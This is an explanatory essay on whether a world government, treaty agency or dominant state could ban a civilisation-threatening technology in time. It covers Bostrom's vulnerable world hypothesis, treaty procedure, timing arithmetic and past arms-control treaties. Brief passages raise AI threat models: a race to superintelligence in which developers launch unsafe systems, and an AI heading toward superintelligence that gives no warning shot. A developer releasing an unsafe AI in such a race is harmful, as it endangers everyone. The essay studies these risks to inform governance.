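# Could a World Government Ban a Catastrophic Technology in Time?

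## The question and the ideas behind it

A world government would be a single body with the power to make and enforce laws that bind every state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) traces proposals for one back to ancient times. Most of their proponents hoped above all to end war. Since 1945 advocates have also argued that science may produce a technology so destructive that every country must outlaw it before anyone builds it or before it spreads.

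No world government exists, so states that want a worldwide ban normally have to negotiate a treaty. A treaty binds only the states that accept it and may take years to come into effect. Whether a world government could do better, or a weaker international authority would be enough, depends on how well each could handle five separate tasks: recognising the danger, making binding law, detecting violations, stopping violators and restraining the enforcer.

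### Easy nukes

In September 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of extracting useful energy from nuclear reactions. Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Physicists later found that a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if the physics had been different, so that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

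Szilard cannot persuade colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, which spreads the secret. Suppose that he and Albert Einstein nevertheless convince President Roosevelt, and the United States bans nuclear physics outside guarded government laboratories. Universities close their physics departments, and the displaced students speculate about the reason. Some of them work it out. Even if nobody leaks the answer, scientists abroad will find it for themselves.

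The government could try to confiscate the ingredients instead, but no society can give up metal, and plenty of glass and batteries would escape confiscation. After a few cities had been destroyed, the public would probably accept very harsh measures. Bostrom imagines summary execution for possessing forbidden materials, paid informers and constant police raids. This is his optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, order collapses and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build a bomb any more.

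The real world escaped this outcome because of a fact of physics that no government chose and nobody knew in advance. The example also shows how much a ban depends on scarcity. Producing bomb material takes a large industrial plant, so inspectors have something to look for and count. In "easy nukes" they have nothing comparable, and the ban fails even though the government believes the warning and acts on it. Bostrom's thought experiment illustrates what such a technology would be like, but it does not make one any more likely.

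### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey (harmful to a degree, or mixed blessings). A black ball would be a technology that by default devastates the civilisation that makes it, and nobody can put a ball back. The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. Stated exactly, it is a conditional: if technological development continues, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless it has by then sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is Bostrom's term for a world order with three features, all of which the present one has:

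1. Limited capacity for preventive policing. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or a small group to break the law, even where more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes the act.
2. Limited capacity for global governance. The world has no reliable way of solving coordination problems between states, particularly where vital national security interests are involved.
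3. Diverse motivations. Many people and many states act largely from self-interest, and a few actors, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

The threshold for devastation is any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts more than a decade. As a share of population, 15 per cent is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu. The Great Depression cut world output by perhaps 15 per cent at most, and most of the loss was recovered within a few years. Bostrom sets the threshold below human extinction because he wants to know when a danger is bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic remedies. For example, someone who values national sovereignty might still prefer a world government to a nuclear holocaust.

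The hypothesis does not imply that civilisation is doomed, since people could change one of the conditions. They could stop developing technology, but a general halt would require nearly all invention to stop everywhere, which Bostrom considers unrealistic and itself a catastrophe. He is more open to narrow limits, such as discouraging research into laser isotope separation, which could make uranium easier to enrich. Changing people's motives also looks weak. He suggests that halving the apocalyptic residual might cut the risk from lone attackers by only 5 or 10 per cent, because with some weapons a single remaining attacker would be enough to cause a catastrophe. The remaining options are policing and global governance.

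Which of these would help depends on how the devastation comes about, and Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability. In Type-1, or "easy nukes", a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual will make devastation extremely likely. He thinks it plausible that this group includes more than one person in a million, which would be more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. In Type-2a, or "safe first strike", powerful actors such as states can devastate civilisation and have incentives to do so. In Type-2b, or "worse global warming", a great many actors each gain from a slightly damaging act, and the combined damage is devastating. This would be true of driving cars and running factories if the climate were so sensitive that ordinary emissions heated it by 15 or 20°C.

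In a Type-0 vulnerability, a technology carries a hidden risk that people set off by accident. In Bostrom's "surprising strangelets" scenario, for example, a physics experiment starts converting ordinary matter into a strange form and destroys the planet. Experts do make errors of this sort on a smaller scale. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield about 6 megatons, and it yielded 15. A world authority would be of little use here because, by definition, the people in charge would go ahead even if they were adequately coordinated, mistakenly believing that the benefits outweighed the harms.

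### States that cannot afford to wait

The "safe first strike" scenario matters most for a ban that has to hold between governments. Bostrom bases it on the Cold War. By the mid-1960s each superpower had a reasonably secure second-strike capability, meaning that enough of its nuclear weapons would survive a surprise attack to destroy the attacker. Missile submarines contributed much to this security, because neither side expected to find and sink the other's whole fleet at once. Earlier American war plans had leaned much further towards striking first in a crisis.

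Now suppose that navies could easily track submarines, that one nuclear explosion could wreck other warheads over a far wider radius, and that nobody could reliably detect a missile launch. Whichever side struck first would destroy the other and suffer relatively little damage itself. War could then start even if neither government wanted it. Each would fear a first strike and know that the other feared one too, so in a crisis waiting would be more dangerous than attacking. Both would be better off without the weapons, but neither could safely give them up alone.

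The harm can also be a risk that someone chooses to take. Before the first nuclear test, scientists on the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the bomb, calculated that an explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. Bostrom imagines that they had instead found a 1 per cent chance that it would, and that another ten years of study would have settled the matter. They would presumably have wanted everyone to wait, but might have gone ahead because they feared that Hitler would not wait. Bostrom notes that a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks, could similarly force a leading developer to choose between launching before the system is safe and losing the lead to someone willing to take greater risks. His other candidates for "safe first strike" include biological weapons and swarms of killer drones.

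Better domestic policing does not solve this problem, because the state itself has the dangerous incentive. It could even make matters worse, since, as Bostrom observes, the bloodiest wars between states have depended on governments' ability to tax, conscript and persuade their own populations. The case requires global governance, by which he means a reliable way of solving the gravest problems between states, even when some have strong reasons to defect or refuse to join. With such governance, he writes, the solution becomes "trivial". The governing institution prohibits destructive use, orders the weapons dismantled and inspects as intrusively as necessary, or perhaps keeps its own arsenal against cheats.

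The word is fair only because the premise assumes an institution that can make nuclear powers disarm. Such an institution would already have overcome the main obstacle. The open question is how to create one, and Bostrom acknowledges that his paper has little to offer on that.

Lone attackers pose a different problem. If one person with a modified pathogen could start a pandemic that killed billions, a treaty between governments would not stop that person. Each state would need to monitor people closely enough to intercept the attempt, and such surveillance raises objections of its own. Global governance would still be necessary, because one country that declined to monitor its citizens this closely, perhaps out of respect for their privacy, would leave everyone else exposed. To ban such a technology worldwide, states must therefore control what people do inside their borders, and global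 governance must ensure that every state does so.

Bostrom calls the truth of the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He sees the hypothesis as one reason to build the institutions he describes, with a strength roughly proportional to the chance that it is correct. He does not conclude that the world should build them, and leaves it to others to weigh that reason against the dangers of a global authority that nobody can resist.

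In *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, Lalitha Sundaram (2023) argues that framing the issue as a choice between leaving science alone and controlling it from above overlooks the ways scientists govern themselves. Her main historical example is the 1970s moratorium on certain experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA joined from different sources). Biologists proposed the pause themselves and apparently kept to it. In 1975 they met at Asilomar, California, to agree on safety guidelines, which later shaped regulation in the United States and elsewhere.

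Asilomar is good evidence that a research community can stop voluntarily and quickly, before any harm has occurred, but much weaker evidence that rival states can do the same. As Sundaram points out, the organisers kept biological warfare off the agenda, so the conference never had to deal with governments that wanted a weapon.

### Three forms of world authority

A "world authority" here means any body that makes or enforces a worldwide ban. Such a body could take very different forms, and an argument for one form does not necessarily support the others.

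A world government would make laws for every state, including those that voted against them, and would have the force to back them up. Political thinkers have long disagreed about how much of this is necessary. In 1713 the Abbé de Saint-Pierre proposed a permanent federation of European princes that would settle their disputes and jointly take up arms against any member that defied it. Rousseau thought the plan perfectly rational, but expected that only a revolution could establish it, and that the revolution might do more harm than the federation would prevent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kant considered a world republic the ultimate ideal, but for the world as it was he recommended a looser federation with no state-like power over its members.

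A treaty agency is more modest than a world government. States create it by agreement and give it specific tasks, such as inspecting factories or tracking dangerous materials, but they keep their armies and most of their sovereignty. One example is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. When such an agency discovers a violation, it generally depends on its member states to respond.

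The remaining possibility is that one dominant state imposes the ban on everyone else. Bostrom accepts that this would in theory be satisfactory for his hypothesis, which concerns whether a ban holds and not whether it is legitimate. He adds that unilateral action may be faster than negotiation. But it requires a state strong enough to coerce all the others, and a world with such a state presumably already has a weak or latent form of global governance.

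### The case made in 1945

All three forms appeared in arguments about the atomic bomb within months of one another. In June 1945, before the bombing of Hiroshima, seven Manhattan Project scientists, Szilard among them, sent the Franck Report (1945) to the US Secretary of War. They wrote that science could promise no effective defence against nuclear weapons and that protection could come only from "the political organization of the world". They wanted a specific agreement against a nuclear arms race until an authority existed that could rule out force altogether. Under the agreement, a control board would station agents at uranium mines and ration the ore. If the parties trusted each other more, the board could instead allow unlimited production and keep account of every pound. The scientists insisted that no paper agreement would suffice without real controls. They also expected other countries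 to overcome the American head start in only three or four years, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

The philosopher Bertrand Russell was writing his first article about the atomic bomb when he heard that Nagasaki had been bombed. The article, republished by the Bertrand Russell Research Centre, describes three possibilities in descending order of preference. In the first, an international authority with its own armed forces would control all uranium and have the sole power to make atomic bombs. Russell thought this utopian because the United States and Soviet Russia would each insist on keeping the means to destroy the other. In the second, America could use its temporary monopoly to force disarmament on every country not closely allied with it, fighting "one or two wars" if necessary, but he doubted that Washington would do it. His last hope was that a single power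 would emerge from the next world war strong enough to keep the peace.

In *Control of Atomic Bomb* (1945), Einstein proposed that the United States, the Soviet Union and Great Britain found a world government and commit all their military strength to it. The Soviet Union would write the first draft of the constitution, to ease its distrust. Smaller nations could then join or stay out. Einstein feared the tyranny of a world government, but he feared another war more. He wanted to act soon and rejected a gradual approach because he thought suspicion would grow while the Americans kept the secret of the bomb. If agreement failed, he expected world government to come anyway, by conquest.

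According to TIME's *Einstein on Politics*, other scientists disliked Einstein's talk of a "secret", and "practical internationalists" politely said nothing about his three-man drafting committee. The scientists had just shown that only the manufacturing process was secret and that it would not remain so for long. In a private letter of the period, now in Vassar College's digital library, Einstein complained that his fellow physicists favoured preventing war by international means but shied away from a world government that alone held military power. He saw no room for compromise between the two.

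Einstein wanted a world government with broader powers than Bostrom's argument requires. It would control all military matters and could intervene in countries where a minority oppressed the majority, because he wanted to abolish war altogether. Bostrom asks only for the capacity to settle disputes when failing to settle them would mean devastation. That still includes preventing wars between great powers, and it is hard to see how a body could do so without much of the strength Einstein had in mind.

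### How a treaty becomes binding

A world government could pass a ban the way a parliament passes a law. Without a world government, states would make a treaty through steps defined in the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* (1999). Negotiators first agree on a text and formally adopt it. At an international conference, adoption requires the votes of two thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule.

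Governments then sign. For most major treaties, signing does not yet bind the state. It signals a willingness to continue and obliges the state in the meantime to refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. A state formally consents to be bound by ratifying the treaty, usually by depositing a document with the government or organisation that has custody of it. The interval between signing and ratification gives governments time to obtain approval at home and pass the legislation that gives the treaty domestic effect, according to the IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*. A state that did not sign can often join later by accession, which has the same legal force as ratification. Some treaties also permit reservations, which let a state join but exempt itself from particular provisions.

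A treaty usually needs more than a few ratifications to enter into force, which is when it becomes binding on the states that have ratified it. Negotiators commonly require a fixed number of ratifications or the consent of a particular category of states, sometimes followed by a waiting period. If the text sets no condition, the default is that every negotiating state must consent first. Even after a treaty enters into force, it binds only the states that have accepted it, so a country determined to build the banned technology can stay out.

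The treaty that codifies these rules shows how long the steps can take. The UN General Assembly first called for a conference on it in December 1966, and the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) opened for signature on 23 May 1969. It entered into force on 27 January 1980, ten years and eight months later. It dealt with legal procedure, not an emergency, so the delay is weak evidence of how fast frightened governments could move.

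## How much time a ban needs and how much it has

Whether a ban comes in time depends on how much notice governments get as well as on how fast they act. A ban that takes ten years to ratify would come too late for some dangers, but states lose nothing by taking that long if nobody will be able to build the technology for a century.

Near the end of his paper, Bostrom doubts that governments would have time to build the necessary institutions once a specific danger came into view. He takes up this question because a reader who expected them to manage it could accept everything earlier in the paper, including that some future invention could devastate civilisation, and still want to leave global governance as it is.

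### Bostrom's argument against waiting

Cooperation is slow even when friendly governments act in good faith and nobody disputes the stakes. Advocates still have to explain why states need an agreement and answer objections. Governments have to negotiate terms they can all accept, work out the details and set up the bodies that will carry out the agreement.

Holdouts slow down an agreement. One state may refuse to join in the hope of better terms, and another may be unable to get the agreement past opponents at home. Bostrom thinks such obstacles can delay progress for decades. He adds that by the time a reluctant state is ready to join, one that had already agreed may have changed its mind.

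A ban may have much less time than that. Bostrom considers the time between when everyone can clearly see a vulnerability and when protection must be in place. It could be short, or even negative if protection is due before everyone has seen the need for it. This could happen if the evidence leaves room for denial, or if the danger involves an information hazard, which is a risk that comes from spreading true information. For example, a government may be unable to explain why it wants to ban a weapon without telling people how to make one.

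Bostrom concludes that it is "problematic" to rely on states to improvise cooperation once a danger is visible. He is firmer about domestic policing. In his example, a leading biology laboratory published a paper last week, and a blogger is now posting a clever way for anybody to use the result for mass destruction. The lead time could be hours or days, but a reliable surveillance system would take many years to build, so it would have to exist already. He suggests that states could build it in advance and leave most of its powers unused, though he concedes that even an idle system might make oppression more likely.

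The argument is strongest for sudden dangers like this one. If a danger gave thirty years' notice, governments might start from nothing and still finish in time. The conclusion that the capacity must exist beforehand therefore depends on whether a ban built from nothing would take longer than the notice governments get.

### Two inequalities

Start the clock on the day when the danger becomes clear to decision makers in at least one government. A ban arrives in time only if:

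recognition + agreement + entry into force + implementation < warning time

Recognition is the time before enough other governments accept the danger to negotiate seriously. Agreement is the time they take to settle a text, and entry into force is the wait for ratifications. Implementation is the time needed to put the ban into practice, which includes passing national laws, hiring inspectors and closing facilities. These last three stages make up the response time. Bostrom measures from a later point, when everyone can see the danger, so his interval equals the warning time minus recognition, and it is negative if recognition takes longer than the warning time.

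A ban that arrives in time can still fail years afterwards, if a state decides to break it and rushes to acquire the banned capability. The ban holds only if:

detection + decision + action < breakout time

Detection lasts until inspectors or intelligence agencies notice the rush and can prove it to others. Decision lasts until the responsible body chooses a response, and action lasts until that response stops the violator. American planners wanted early danger signals for atomic energy in 1946 because they worried about the total time these three stages would take.

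Once states have established a ban in time, they must also stop every cheat in time for as long as the ban lasts. Their margin can shrink from one decade to the next even if no government changes its policy. If laser isotope separation made enrichment plants smaller, for example, the plants would take longer to detect and perhaps less time to build.

Governments can also gain time by delaying the danger. Bostrom proposes "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Even a month's delay could matter, he writes, if a technology creates a significant risk every month until defences are ready. Some weapons would also be hard to use at first. If several years passed before an average person could master one, laboratories could meanwhile screen the few specialists able to use it, while governments prepared a more lasting solution.

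### An invented example

Suppose one government understands today that in 36 months a new technique will let any competent laboratory make a pathogen that could kill billions of people. The table compares an ordinary treaty with a standing authority that can pass binding laws by majority vote. All the figures are invented, and real treaties have taken anywhere from months to decades.

| Step | Ordinary treaty (months) | Standing authority (months) |
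|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 10 | 10 |
| Agreement | 24 | 3 |
| Entry into force | 18 | 1 |
| Implementation | 12 | 12 |
| **Total** | **64** | **26** |
| Warning time | 36 | 36 |
| Result | 28 months late | 10 months early |

The authority saves 38 months, all on agreement and entry into force. It saves nothing on recognition, because its members must believe the warning before they will vote for a ban. It saves nothing on implementation either, because inspectors still have to learn what to look for and laboratories still have to register or surrender their equipment. Recognition and implementation together take 22 months, so if the warning time were only 20 months, the authority would be too late even if it passed the law immediately.

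A permanent scientific staff might help governments recognize a danger sooner, and trained inspectors might help them implement a ban faster. But a treaty agency could employ both without the power to make law. So "capacity" in Bostrom's conclusion covers several different investments, and a world legislature is the right one only where reaching agreement is the slowest step.

Suppose the ban is in force and a violator needs 8 months to break out. Inspectors detect the attempt after 3 months, and stopping it takes 2. If the parties to a treaty take 5 months to decide what to do, the total is 10 months and the violator succeeds. An authority that decides in 1 month needs only 6 months in total and stops the violator. But if detection takes 6 months instead of 3, the authority needs 9 months and fails as well.

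### Whether anyone can recognise the danger early

The example optimistically assumes that one government understands the danger three years ahead. In *The social control of technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a "dilemma of control". Early in a technology's development, nobody can predict its social effects, and by the time they are apparent, the technology is often too embedded in society and the economy to control easily. So recognizing the danger is the slow step early on, but agreeing on a ban becomes the slow step later because companies, workers or armed forces then have an interest in keeping the technology.

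Collingridge wanted societies to keep their technologies correctable rather than rely on better forecasting, so that they could change course easily after finding a mistake. That is sensible advice for a pesticide or a motorway, but it offers little protection against a black-ball technology, since people might discover the mistake only through the catastrophe.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, compares the dilemma with about forty years of experience and finds it real but not disabling. Regulators have generally coped when a new technology does harm in a familiar way, such as through a pollutant that chemists already understand. They have also coped with reactors and airliners, where a limited number of competent organisations build in several layers of protection and so don't have to predict every failure. Dangerous research has been manageable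 too, because public funders can halt it and the scientists involved form a small community. The United States, for instance, suspended funding for experiments to make highly lethal influenza viruses transmissible among mammals.

The record is worse when nobody had previously identified how a technology does harm. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were already in wide industrial use when chemists discovered in the 1970s that they could destroy the ozone layer, so regulators faced a scientific dispute and an established industry at the same time. Loosely defined technologies are also difficult to ban, and the article's examples include synthetic biology and artificial intelligence. A ban has to define what it covers, and researchers easily worked around the clumsy definitions that legislators used against cloning and stem-cell research.

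Even the successes are only partly reassuring. Pollution controls usually lagged behind the pollution and then caught up, which works only if the environment does not collapse first. According to the article, the experts who let the riskiest research proceed may simply have been lucky. The research stage still looks like the best time for a ban, since funders can stop the work and no industry depends on it yet, but the evidence of danger is also weakest then.

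The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, thinks people could find the dangers earlier if they looked systematically. He objects to Bostrom's picture of invention as drawing balls blindly from an urn. Technologies depend on one another, so researchers could chart which ones lead to which, as strategy games do with a "tech tree", and mark the dangerous branches before anyone reaches them. Bostrom partly agrees. He suggests giving the balls textures that correlate with their colours, so that people get a clue before they draw.

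Ćirković considers the objection that the map would be too complex to draw. He replies that experts have often declared things impossible shortly before somebody did them, and cites Orville Wright's statement that no aeroplane would ever fly from New York to Paris. But the example also counts against him, because it shows a leading expert failing to foresee the next steps in his own field. A good map would also be an information hazard, since it would show attackers where to look. Bostrom notes that risk assessment can increase risk in this way.

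A government that understands the danger faces the same dilemma as Szilard in "easy nukes". If it withholds the details, others take longer to recognize the danger, but sharing them may shorten the warning time. To get a worldwide treaty, it would have to persuade officials and legislators in nearly two hundred countries.

A secret shared with that many people is unlikely to last. If 50 people know a secret and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of publishing it, the chance that at least one will do so is about 92 per cent. Some may publish on principle. In the late 1970s the American magazine *The Progressive* decided to print secrets about the hydrogen bomb despite a legal challenge from the Department of Energy, and the article's author argued that secrecy helped to perpetuate the weapons. Attempts at secrecy can also attract attention, as Bostrom thinks may have happened when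 scientists debated in public whether to withhold research on bird flu. He cautions that a truly successful attempt to suppress a discovery would probably have left no trace in the historical record.

### Hanson's case for waiting

The economist Robin Hanson questions whether the danger is growing. In a 2018 blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he writes that he has yet to see a data series showing that small groups can do more and more damage, whether with guns, germs or computer hacking. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone could 200 or 2,000 years earlier. He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who plotted an index of the lethality of weapons through history. The index rises very steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but an AK-47 rifle and a nuclear weapon are about equally lethal per dollar, and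 the heavier weapons need large support teams.

This is reasonable evidence against a steady drift towards "easy nukes", but weaker evidence against a single discovery that breaks the trend, because that would not show up in the data beforehand. It gives no reassurance about states, which can afford the support teams.

Hanson also worries that basing policy on extreme cases leads to bad policy. People can imagine unlikely catastrophes that more governance would prevent and others that it would cause. He sees no easy way to weigh one set against the other, and Bostrom does not claim to have done so.

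Hanson's argument about timing is more general. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview, he says that people should normally wait for a problem to take concrete form, because by then they will know more and have more resources to spend on it. His example is asking people in the year 1000 to prepare for nuclear war. In his view, early work makes sense only if progress is "lumpy", meaning it comes in a few big jumps with little warning. If a jump could come at any time and the average wait were two centuries, the chance would be about 1 in 200 each year, which he accepts would justify preparing now.

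But Hanson thinks most innovation consists of many small steps. The performance of the best locomotives, for example, rose fairly smoothly from about 1800. In a 2022 post, *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, he adds that change often comes in jumps in narrow fields, but that these average out across broad ones. Both pieces are mainly about AI, which he expected in 2019 to take at least a century to reach human level. AI has since advanced much faster than he forecast, so the general argument can't rely on the forecast.

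Smooth progress gives people something to watch, but watching helps only if they can finish their preparations before the danger arrives. Hanson says in the interview that people should start to build a research field when building it would take roughly as long as the time left until they need it. This is the same test as the first inequality. If an international institution takes decades to create, by his rule people should start decades ahead. In his 1-in-200 case, an authority that took 20 years to build would have almost a 10 per cent chance of arriving too late, even if states began today.

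Hanson's point about averaging does not help much either, because a ban applies to a narrow field, such as one method of enriching uranium or one type of experiment on viruses. He accepts that progress in such narrow fields is often lumpy.

He is more persuasive about false alarms. He fears that if experts warn the public too early, people will learn to dismiss the warnings and take the problem less seriously when it becomes acute. Recognizing the danger would then take longer, just when time was short. This is a good reason to be careful about alarming the public, though it is a weaker objection to quietly training inspectors.

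### Waiting for a disaster

Many people expect a smaller disaster, often called a warning shot, to give governments the will to act before a larger one. Chatham House, a policy institute in London, argues that a crisis can speed up decisions and weaken vetoes, and that international regimes have rarely emerged from foresight alone. Its main example is the 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant, after which governments adopted binding conventions on nuclear safety that Cold War tensions had blocked. It also cites the attacks of September 2001 and the financial crisis of 2007–08, but acknowledges that not every crisis changes how the world is governed.

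Chernobyl shows that a shock can cut the time needed for recognition and agreement to months. It also supports Bostrom's view that the capacity should exist beforehand, because the IAEA already had technical experts and both superpowers were members. But the conventions required relatively little of states, which had to notify one another of accidents and cooperate in emergencies but did not have to give up any reactors.

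*Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is less hopeful. Before COVID-19, some biosecurity experts feared that a laboratory leak could start a pandemic, and researchers still dispute whether one caused COVID-19. In August 2025 the riskiest experiments on viruses continued around the world with few restrictions, even though the mere possibility that a leak caused the pandemic might have led governments to ban them. The United States did seem inclined to stop funding them. No pandemic had prompted the earlier American suspension.

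Governments may also respond to the wrong thing. Terrorists based mainly in Afghanistan organised the attacks of September 2001, but the United States later overthrew the government of Iraq as well. Some American officials had wanted to do so before the attacks, which gave them an opportunity. The supplement concludes that a shock mostly helps people who already have a plan.

Some dangers may not produce a smaller disaster first as a warning. The first release of a sufficiently lethal pathogen could itself be the catastrophe. Similarly, according to the supplement, an AI that is a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet. Bostrom thinks people may never become willing to act without evidence as unmistakable as the ruined cities in the "easy nukes" scenario.

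Bostrom's main historical evidence is the Cold War. For decades both superpowers knew that an accident or a crisis could destroy them. Scrapping most of their nuclear weapons would have greatly reduced the danger and saved a large part of the more than 10 trillion dollars that the world spent on them. Yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. Bostrom calls it shaky ground to rest the fate of civilisation on the possibility that a greater danger would have forced governments to agree. A more dangerous technology might also give states stronger reasons to cheat on an agreement or stay out of it.

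The nuclear record is less clear-cut than this suggests. People agreed that nuclear war would be terrible but disagreed about how likely it was. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and one in two, whereas the political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller thought the risk had always been very low. Many governments also believed that the weapons kept the peace. Disarmament required them to give up weapons they already had and relied on, and a ban on a technology that nobody had yet built would require less of them. In a footnote, Bostrom mentions the Montreal Protocol, under which states phased out CFCs, as a case in which they did solve a global problem, but he calls the world's efforts on climate change discouraging.

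## How long past bans took

The invented pathogen treaty took two years to negotiate and another eighteen months to enter into force. Most real bans have taken longer. The table covers eight bans on weapons or weapons tests and the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The warning is the event or publication that first made the danger clear to the public. The proposal is the first formal call by a government or official body for roughly the ban that states later agreed to.

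| Ban | Public warning | First formal proposal | Signature | In force | Destruction complete | Proposal to signature | Signature to force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | Mar 1954 (Castle Bravo fallout) | Apr 1954 (India) | Aug 1963 | Oct 1963 | n/a | 9 y 4 m | 2 m |
| Outer Space Treaty | Oct 1957 (Sputnik) | Sept 1960 (United States) | Jan 1967 | Oct 1967 | n/a | 6 y 4 m | 9 m |
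| Biological Weapons Convention | June 1925 (Geneva Protocol) | Aug 1968 (Britain) | Apr 1972 | Mar 1975 | Due Dec 1975, never verified | 3 y 8 m | 2 y 11 m |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Apr 1915 (gas attack at Ypres) | Sept 1969 (Soviet Union) | Jan 1993 | Apr 1997 | July 2023 (declared stocks) | 23 y 4 m | 4 y 3 m |
| Montreal Protocol | June 1974 (first paper on CFCs and ozone) | 1983 (Nordic states) | Sept 1987 | Jan 1989 | 2010 (CFC deadline) | about 4 y | 1 y 4 m |
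| Blinding-lasers protocol | 1986 (Red Cross conference) | 1994 (Sweden) | Oct 1995 (adopted) | July 1998 | n/a | 1–2 y | 2 y 9 m |
| Mine Ban Treaty | Oct 1992 (campaign founded) | Oct 1996 (Canada) | Dec 1997 | Mar 1999 | Varies by member | 1 y 2 m | 1 y 3 m |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | Mar 1954 (Castle Bravo fallout) | Apr 1954 (India) | Sept 1996 | Not in force | n/a | 42 y 5 m | over 30 y so far |
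| 2017 nuclear-weapon ban | Aug 1945 (Hiroshima) | Aug 2016 (UN working group) | Sept 2017 | Jan 2021 | No holder has joined | 1 y 1 m | 3 y 4 m |

The dates of signature and entry into force are on record, but the starting dates involve judgement. The Soviet Union proposed outlawing atomic weapons in 1946, so one could fairly count 71 years to the signing of the 2017 treaty instead of 13 months. The 42 years for the comprehensive test ban include long periods when nobody was negotiating, and the final round of talks lasted less than three years.

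The median time from proposal to signature was about four years. From proposal to entry into force, it was six years and seven months, counting the comprehensive test ban as the slowest. From public warning to entry into force, it was more than fourteen years. Only the Mine Ban Treaty went from proposal to entry into force within the 36 months available in the invented pathogen scenario, and this comparison allows no time for recognising the danger beforehand or putting the ban into practice afterwards.

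These nine cases are a small sample biased toward success, because all of them at least produced a treaty. Other talks have ended without one. *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (Trager, 2022) describes eight years of talks between governments on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human operator. At the end of 2021, the governments had found virtually no common ground and barely managed to agree on ten more days of meetings.

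### What the fast treaties left out

American, British and Soviet negotiators had been discussing a test ban for almost five years when they settled the Partial Test Ban Treaty in Moscow between 15 and 25 July 1963. The treaty is sometimes taken to show how quickly rivals can act after a fright, because the Cuban missile crisis had come only nine months earlier. The earlier talks, which began in Geneva in October 1958, had stalled over inspection. Seismologists could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to visit suspicious sites. By early 1963 they were asking for seven visits a year, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than two or three.

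The Moscow treaty avoided the problem of detecting underground tests by not banning them. Each side could detect explosions in the atmosphere, under water and in space with its own instruments. The Western powers had already proposed a draft partial ban in August 1962, and the treaty needed only three ratifications to enter into force. Both superpowers kept testing underground for decades. France and China never joined, and China tested in the atmosphere until 1980.

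The Mine Ban Treaty was fast for a different reason. The states that wanted a complete ban negotiated it among themselves, under rules that let a two-thirds majority decide. Earlier talks under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus, had only limited the use of landmines. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, ended a conference in Ottawa by inviting governments to return and sign a complete ban before the end of 1997. During the negotiations the United States asked for an exception for Korea, failed to get it and did not sign. Russia, China, India and Pakistan did not join either.

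The members have since destroyed tens of millions of mines, so the treaty achieved a good deal without the largest holders. It has been less durable among states that feel threatened. In 2025 five members that border Russia (Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland) gave the six months' notice that the treaty requires for leaving.

Governments negotiated the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons in only about four weeks of sessions. 122 states voted for it, but all nine nuclear-armed states stayed away. Its supporters hope it will stigmatise the weapons over time, but so far it has not bound any state that has them.

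A ban that leaves out a weapon's holders is tolerable if the weapon does damage roughly in proportion to the number in use. Banning half the world's landmines, for example, spares many people. Such a ban makes little sense for a technology that a single holder could use to devastate civilisation. But if nobody has built the technology yet, there are no holders to leave out, so a quick treaty among willing states could in principle include everyone it needs to.

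### What slowed the others

Disputes over inspection also delayed the Chemical Weapons Convention. Ordinary chemical companies make or use many of the ingredients of nerve agents, so a credible ban required inspections of private factories as well as arsenals. The Soviet Union resisted intrusive inspection until 1987, and the United States resumed production of chemical weapons that same year. Negotiators finished the text only after the Cold War had ended, and the treaty then needed 65 ratifications to take effect.

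Destroying the weapons took longer than agreeing to destroy them. Members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents and originally had until 2007 to destroy them. Russia finished in 2017. The United States, where residents near the depots objected to incinerators, finished in July 2023, more than 26 years after the convention entered into force. Implementation took one year in the invented example, which would be far too short for a weapon that armies already stored in bulk.

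The comprehensive test ban shows how a single clause can stop a finished treaty. All 44 named states, chosen because they had nuclear reactors, must ratify it before it enters into force, so each has a veto. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed it. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, which raised the number of missing ratifications to nine.

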